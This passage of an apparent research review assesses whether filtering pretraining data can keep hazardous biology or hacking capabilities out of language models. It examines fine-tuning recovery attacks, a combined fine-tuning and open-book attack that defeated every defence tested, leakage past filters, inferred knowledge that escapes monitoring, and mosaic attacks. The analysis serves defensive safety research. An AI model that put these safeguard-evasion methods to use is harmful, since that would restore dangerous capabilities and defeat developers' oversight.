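A high loss is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it would take to restore a capability. In Glarou and Jaggi's models of 521 million parameters, document filtering raised the loss on medical papers by 0.23, adding RMU raised it by 3.28, and DETER, their method for suppressing capabilities during pretraining, raised it by 11.10. RMU's increase was 14 times that of filtering, but reversing RMU took only 1.4 times as much fine-tuning as reversing filtering.

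The DETER model's loss is too high to be explained by ignorance alone. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary size, would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. If the vocabulary in these experiments is about that size, the DETER model gives the words of medical papers less probability on average than random guessing would. A reference model that had never been trained on medical text would do better, because it could still predict the ordinary English in those papers.

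Damage near the model's output can cause excessive loss. The last layer gives each possible token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores after "The virus enters the cell by binding to a" are 4 for "receptor", 2 for "ribosome" and 0 for "wicket". The probability of "receptor" is then 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If deleting some parameters lowers the score of every biology word by 10, the probability of "receptor" falls to 0.0025 and the loss rises to 6.0. The high loss suggests that the model has lost its knowledge of biology, but it still ranks "receptor" above "ribosome", and adding 10 back to the scores of the biology words would restore the original probabilities.

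Shilov and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the loss. After deleting the reserved parameters, they train one adjustment b for each token in the vocabulary, so that

p(v) = e^(z_v + b_v) / Σ e^(z_u + b_u)

where z_v is the model's score for token v and the sum runs over all tokens u. The adjustment is the same in every sentence, so it can make biology words more common in general but can't tell the model which one fits. If the model had truly lost the difference between "receptor" and "ribosome", and each was correct half the time, no fixed adjustment could bring the average loss below ln 2, or 0.69.

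A few tokens with very high losses can also raise the average while the model still predicts most biology text well. If 95 of every 100 biology tokens have a loss of 2 and the other five have a loss of 42, the average is 4, the same as if every token had a loss of 4. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the calibrated loss of each token in their biology test articles. Their method had raised the loss moderately on many tokens rather than extremely on a few, so the removal was broad.

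Calibration undoes only the simplest kind of concealment. RMU scrambles activations in the middle of the network, and adjusting the output scores would not unscramble them. Fine-tuning is a better test for this kind of concealment.

### Three recovery costs for document filtering

Three of the studies fine-tuned models whose developers had filtered whole documents out of the training data. The table compares the results. The percentages are calculated from the token counts in the papers.

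| Study | Parameters | Target domain | Target-domain tokens in the attack | Share of pretraining tokens | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | 305 million | 0.06% | The attack ended, with the filtered models still resisting |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 million (weak filter), 92 million (strict filter) | 2.3% to 2.5% | Loss on biology articles matched the unfiltered model's |
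| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's |

Model size explains little of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at nine times that size. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were the largest, withstood the most text. Filter accuracy doesn't explain much either, since O'Brien and colleagues' word list and Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had almost the same recall and precision on their test sets.

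The stopping point probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the filtered model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. Both models had trained on educational web pages, so a few steps on research papers would teach either of them the style of such papers. The filtered model started only about 0.2 behind, and learning the style could close a gap of that size without teaching it much medicine.

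Their exam results support this explanation. At the three smaller sizes, when the filtered models had caught up on medical papers, they were still no better at medical exam questions than before the attack. So 0.10 million tokens is enough to match a text score, but recovering medical ability takes more, and how much more is unknown.

The attacker in Shilov and colleagues' study could not make such an easy gain. The models had trained on Wikipedia, and both the attack and the test used Wikipedia articles, so the filtered models already knew the style and had to learn the biology. This explanation is inferred from the two studies' designs, and neither paper tests it.

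The batch size, the amount of text in each training step, widens the gap further. Glarou and Jaggi's attack used about 41,000 tokens per step, so their filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters recovered in two or three steps. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology per step, plus an equal amount of other text, and needed 325 to 350 steps. Counted in steps, the gap between the two studies is about 135-fold instead of 900-fold. With a smaller batch, Shilov and colleagues might have reached the same point using less text.

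O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions and stopped training at a fixed limit, so their figure of 305 million tokens is not directly comparable with either recovery figure. Their learning rate may also have slowed the attack. They report tuning the attack as well as they could, but they used one rate, 0.00002, throughout. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that worked fastest on each model, and with the common optimizer AdamW it was 25 to 50 times higher. Large models usually need lower rates than small ones, so the low rate may explain only part of the difference in results. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could settle the question by repeating the attack at a range of rates.

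### Twenty times a small number

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, recovering the unwanted capability took 20 times as many tokens after DETER as after filtering, but still only 0.010% as many as pretraining. If each paper had about 6,200 tokens, the average in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, an attacker would need about 340 papers to recover the capability after DETER and about 16 after filtering.

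The 20-fold ratio is imprecise because it divides about 51 training steps by only about 2.5. If filtering had taken two steps, the ratio would be about 25, and if it had taken three, it would be 17. DETER's advantage is still much too large to be an effect of rounding.

A ratio is useful for choosing between methods because it shows which one makes the attacker work harder under the same conditions. Whether the extra work would stop anyone depends on the total amount of work and on which resources are scarce. Anyone who can run three training steps can also run 51. Finding 340 good papers instead of 16 could be an obstacle in a narrow and dangerous subject, though not in medicine.

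Comparing attacks by their number of steps can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues' attack had 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues' longest attacks on TAR, but it used 16 passages per step, while theirs used up to 128. It therefore processed at least 2.5 times as many passages, but possibly not much more than that.

### Attackers weaker than real ones

A failed attack shows only that this particular attack was not enough to get the capability from the model, so it is weaker evidence than a successful attack, which proves that the capability can be obtained. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, and consider it likely that other attacks would get more of the capability out of their models.

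The researchers found two stronger attacks themselves. In later experiments, gradually raising the learning rate at the start of fine-tuning made it slightly more effective. A combined attack, in which they fine-tuned a model and then gave it a passage containing the answer, was far more damaging. It defeated every defence they tried, including filtering together with circuit breaking.

The reporting of the main attack also favours the defence. The plots show the average of four runs, which included both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but a real attacker would keep the best of the four. The shaded band around each average combines the difference between the two kinds of attack with random variation, so it doesn't show how reliable either kind is.

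The choice of optimizer also changes the result. Glarou and Jaggi trained their main models with Muon, a newer optimizer, and found that an attacker who used AdamW against these models made slower progress. When they used AdamW for both pretraining and the attack, the smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens to recover instead of 0.13 million. The subject and the filter were the same in both cases, so the number of tokens needed to recover depends partly on the training recipe. Glarou and Jaggi also cite Qi and colleagues' finding that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability developers have reported for their safeguards.

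### Single runs and convenient subjects

Few of these experiments repeated the pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model once. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs were done under a $476,000 computing contract, which helps explain why their tables compare individual models. Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia losses over three runs, but their models were about a twenty-seventh the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. Chance could easily explain small differences, such as one filter's lead of a point or two over another, but it is unlikely to explain large ones, such as the difference between filtering and circuit breaking under attack.

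Researchers also have to choose subjects that their models can learn. Rathi and Radford used educational web pages because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant exams after training on ordinary web pages. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark, and biology made up a larger share of the training text than the researchers think a dangerous subject would in practice.

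These choices could bias the results either way. Medicine is harder to filter out of web text than a rare speciality, and its papers are easier for an attacker to find. Both differences make prevention look weaker than it might be for a specialised weapon. But a developer can also describe medicine easily and collect plenty of examples to train a classifier, which may not be possible for a subject that only a few experts understand.

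WMDP is closer to the real concern but tests only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that causing harm with biology may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model could score poorly on WMDP and still help someone who already had the facts.

### What a convincing test would contain

A developer might want to argue that a model is safe to release because it is unable to do something. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers which hold that resistance to many different kinds of tampering would be strong evidence for such a claim. The weaknesses of the existing experiments suggest what the test should include:

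- **Controls.** The tester should compare the treated model with an unfiltered model and, at sizes where this is affordable, with a reference model trained on carefully cleaned data. All of them should get the same fine-tuning, so that learning the style of the attack text doesn't count as recovery.
- **Several measures of ability.** These should include questions without answer options, written answers and calibrated loss. The questions should come from sources that the developer didn't use to build the filter.
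- **A search for hidden knowledge.** Fine-tuning on harmless text, or on some facts while testing others, as Deeb and Roger did, can reveal what the model already knows without teaching it the answers.
- **A determined attacker.** People independent of the developer should try many learning rates, optimizers and combinations of methods, and report their best result. They should continue until the capability returns, and give the cost in documents and computing time as well as steps.
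- **Repetition.** At least some of the comparisons should cover several pretraining runs, several model sizes and more than one subject.

None of the four studies meets all of these conditions. Rathi and Radford come close on measures of ability, Glarou and Jaggi on tuning the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues on the search for hidden knowledge. Repeating pretraining is expensive, but most of the other conditions require only fine-tuning and better questions.

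## Whether prevention can be complete

Better tests would show more reliably whether a model lacks a capability, but they wouldn't establish that withholding the relevant training material is enough to prevent it. A model might still learn the capability from passages the filter missed, infer it from permitted facts, pick it up from a user's prompt, or develop it through general ability that no particular document teaches.

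### French in an English corpus

GPT-2's French is the standard example of a model learning from the small amount of data that filtering missed. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training data, so the model's ability to translate was a surprise. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, reports that a language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus, or one part in 4,000. Researchers normally used about 500 times as much French to train a translation system without paired sentences.

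The researchers put a few example translations in the prompt and scored GPT-2's attempts with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built bilingual word list. So GPT-2 could read a little French but hardly write any. Its strong English probably let it turn a few recognised French words into a plausible sentence. A model that knows general biology well might likewise make good use of a few pages of virology.

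Language filters generally let through some text in the languages they are meant to exclude. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that six supposedly English corpora each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of them, C4, had already passed through a classifier meant to exclude such text. They then tested how well models could label parts of speech in dozens of languages. When they read the labels off the models' existing activations, the English model RoBERTa trailed XLM-R, a deliberately multilingual model, by an average of 12.5 points. After fine-tuning on the task, it trailed by only 2.65 points. RoBERTa also tended to do better in languages that were more common in its training data, which suggests that the leftover text helped.

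Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all the foreign-language text from a large web corpus. Hazardous virology is harder for a classifier to detect than French, which is recognizable from nearly every word.

### Amount or share

How much a model learns from unwanted text that filters miss may depend less on the amount of that text than on its share of the corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), researchers mixed biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts models learned. Models learned very little until the biographies reached a certain share of the data, after which accuracy rose steeply. Training for longer below that threshold barely helped. For a given share, accuracy also stayed low until the model reached a certain size, then quickly climbed past 60%. The size needed was smaller when the share was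 larger. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold for share.

Suppose hazardous virology makes up 0.1% of a corpus of one trillion tokens, and a filter catches 98% of it. The remaining 20 million tokens, or roughly 80 megabytes, are eight times as much text as the French in GPT-2's training data. But they make up only 0.002% of the corpus, about a twelfth of the French share. If what a model learns depends on the amount of hazardous text left, every filter becomes less effective as corpora grow. If it depends on the share instead, a filter that catches 98% works equally well in a corpus of any size, until the model is large enough to learn from the share that remains.

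A developer who tested a filter only on small models might get no warning of that jump. Filtering could even appear to work better as models grew, because the unfiltered model would keep learning while the filtered one stayed below its threshold. This could reconcile the result with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering grew more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters, though nobody has shown that it does. Biographies are also an artificial case, since knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. Documents about virology support one another, which may let a model learn from a smaller share.

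Models trained only on text from before a chosen date offer some evidence at a larger size. The target domain is everything that happened after that date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published up to about 1930. Its developers converted scanned pages with conventional character recognition because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts into old documents. According to AI Beat (2026), the developers acknowledge that talkie still knows something of Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so knowing about him is weak evidence that the filter failed, but knowing about the war suggests that some later text got through.

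*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested similar models for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events and measured how well they predicted text from different periods. Their predictions got worse around the cutoff date and were worse overall after it, while a modern Llama model showed no such decline. Withholding data evidently had a large effect in these models. But a publication date is an unusually clear criterion for filtering, and a developer filtering out virology has no criterion as clear.

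### Facts that no document states

A filter that removed every explicit statement of a fact would still leave clues to it in the training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could learn a fact that its training data only implied. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with meaningless names, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance usually settles which is right.

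The researchers used five hidden places, the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. They measured distances only to cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the location, and added small random errors so that the model couldn't match distances it had memorised. At test time the prompt contained none of the statements, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city the label stood for, it was right 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about local food, giving the right food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

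In another task, each training example was one toss of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. By comparing the probabilities the models gave to each bias, the researchers could still tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

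The inference seems to happen during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training GPT-3.5 on them, the model essentially failed the city and coin tasks. It wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning in this test either.

They called the ability unreliable, especially with complicated hidden facts, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to use it in dangerous settings. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, and both are now old, so their failures are poor evidence about newer models.

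The more lasting objection is that the experiment's design made the task easier than inferring something the training data never described. GPT-3.5's training data already covered where Paris is and what people eat there, so the model had to infer that an unfamiliar label referred to a familiar city. A developer who withholds a method for reconstructing a virus removes the description of the method as well as its name.

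Later tests cover a wider range of inferences, but they have much the same limit, because the model already had the relevant concept in each of them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that models trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices could afterwards describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples of behaviour they meet later. A model can also pick up a trait from data that shows a reader no sign of it, as in subliminal learning.

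A developer could try to remove the clues too. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that descriptions of standard laboratory protocols might contain implicit evidence about a hazardous fact. Deleting those protocols would deprive the model of knowledge that biologists need, and the developer would have to guess in advance which harmless facts a model might combine.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

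Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary model that builds all its concepts from six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger perfectly, but has to keep "big" and "striped" because the concept of a zebra depends on them. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

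In symbols, where M is the original model, M̂ the treated one and x the forbidden question,

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

After unlearning, a model still answers as the original would when given the right prompt. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this is true even of a model that never trained on the material, and no unlearning method can do better than never having trained on it. They conclude that developers must also screen a model's inputs and outputs.

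Their paper presents an argument without experiments, and the argument is weaker the more information the user has to supply. A tiger can be defined in three words, but instructions for reconstructing a virus might take hundreds of pages, and someone who has those pages already has much of what the developer withheld. The argument also requires a model that can use a long prompt. GPT-3.5's failure with 200 examples shows that a prompt doesn't always replace training, although GPT-4 did better in Treutlein and colleagues' early trials.

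O'Brien and colleagues tested the easy case, in which the model is given the information it needs. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of Li and colleagues' hazardous biology papers. The instructions asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard at first but trivial after reading the abstract. The models being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version, and saw the abstract as well in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one.

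Since the abstract makes the questions trivial, this shows that a filtered model can still read a biology paper. The test doesn't address the harder question of whether the model could apply the paper or combine it with ten others.

Circuit breaking lowered the open-book scores even though the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text whether the facts come from the parameters or the prompt. The attack that defeated every defence combined this open-book prompt with fine-tuning. It probably worked because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract in the prompt supplies the facts that the filter removed, so the attacker doesn't have to teach the model the whole subject.

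### Search engines and monitors

Looking up a fact through a model may not help much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if hazardous information is easy to search for, a person can use the search tool without the model. This argument is convincing when a single passage contains the answer, as in their test, but less so when a novice has to find twenty papers, understand them and work out why an experiment failed. A model with good general abilities could help with all of that, and the open-book scores don't measure how much.

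Withholding a fact could also make its use easier to notice. Treutlein and colleagues warn that knowledge a model infers during training is hard to monitor, because the model can use it without writing it down. A model that lacks the fact has to search for it, get it from the user or work it out step by step. Each of these leaves text that a company can screen, provided the model writes out its working. Screening would still miss whatever the model had inferred during training. It can also fail when a user splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and assembles the answers, which Shumailov and colleagues call a mosaic attack. They add that a malicious user may learn from a refusal which chemical recipes are worth pursuing.

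O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in filtered models still being able to use supplied text when the model runs on a company's servers. The company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. It would then need just one model, and could withdraw access to the database at any time. People who download an open-weight model don't get this database, but no one can monitor their prompts or stop them from building their own.

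### Skills without source documents

Some capabilities don't depend on text about the target domain, and finding flaws in software is the clearest case. Suppose a program reads a number from an incoming message, then copies that many characters into a space that holds 64. Anyone who understands copying can see that if the number is 500, the program will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Even if a developer deleted every article about computer attacks from the training data, a model that was good at programming would probably still find such flaws.

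Models can pick up some programming without having read any code in training. *Introducing talkie*, written by the developers of the talkie model, reports that the model solved some Python problems when given a few example functions in the prompt. Its training text was from before 1931, and Python first appeared in 1991. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

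That is a small achievement, and the scoring was generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem. Some modern text may also have leaked into the training data. Still, the cutoff date was meant to exclude all of modern computing, which is far more than any developer would remove from a model meant to be useful.

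Training by trial and error can then turn a rare success into a dependable skill. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In a simple version with one parameter, a successful attempt changes w by

η × reward × (1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gave to that approach, and a failed attempt earns no reward and changes nothing. Let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) as before, and start w at −4, so that the model tries the approach that breaks into a program only 1.8% of the time. With η at 0.5 and a reward of 1, one success raises w to −3.51 and p to 2.9%. The training used no document about attacks. It needed a program to practise on and an automatic check of whether the attempt had worked.

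Filtering could still slow this down. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, which is about 56 when p is 1.8%. If filtering cut p to 0.018%, it would need about 5,600. If p were effectively zero, no attempt would earn a reward and the skill wouldn't develop this way. But a trainer can start with easier programs and work up, without needing an expert to write anything. A model that can run code can also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program thousands of random inputs to see which ones crash it, without knowing any particular flaw in advance.

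O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models through practice, and neither did Rathi and Radford in their recovery tests. Their results therefore show how filtered models respond to more text about the target domain, but not what the models could learn through practice.

### Sorting the targets

How complete prevention can be depends on what the developer wants to keep out of the model. The table sorts these targets by how closely they depend on particular documents.

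| Target | Example | What withholding can achieve | How the capability can still arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | The result of one unusual experiment | Near-complete absence | Someone supplies the fact |
| Body of expertise | Virology | Weaker ability that takes longer to restore | Missed passages, inference, retrieval, fine-tuning |
| General skill | Finding software flaws | Loss of some supporting facts | General ability, practice, tools |

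Prevention should work best for rare facts. If a fact appears in a handful of documents and nothing else implies it, deleting those documents leaves no knowledge of it in the model for an attacker to recover. Training the model on similar facts doesn't help the attacker much either, as Deeb and Roger found with invented birthdays. The attacker can paste the fact into a prompt, but only after finding it somewhere else. However, the developer must know which facts to look for, and a list of them would itself be dangerous.

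Preventing a model from learning a whole field, such as virology, is a matter of degree. Thousands of documents teach virology, their contents overlap, and some of what they contain can be inferred from general biology. A filter that misses a few per cent of them therefore leaves the model with more than a few isolated facts. Developers can realistically aim to make the model much worse at the subject and harder to teach, though larger models may need a better filter to achieve the same result.

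Developers mostly cannot prevent a model from learning general skills because, as Triantafillou and colleagues noted, no particular subset of the data teaches them. A developer can withhold details of known software flaws, but a model that is good at programming will find new ones. The only dependable way to prevent this is to build a model that is worse at programming.

Many dangerous tasks need all three, so prevention can make such a task fail without removing every part of it. Suppose a task has five independent, necessary steps, and a model can help a novice through each with a probability of 90%. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If withholding one rare fact lowers one step to 10%, the chance falls to about 7%, even though the model is still as good at the other four. The chance returns to 59% if the novice can look that step up or pay somebody to do it.
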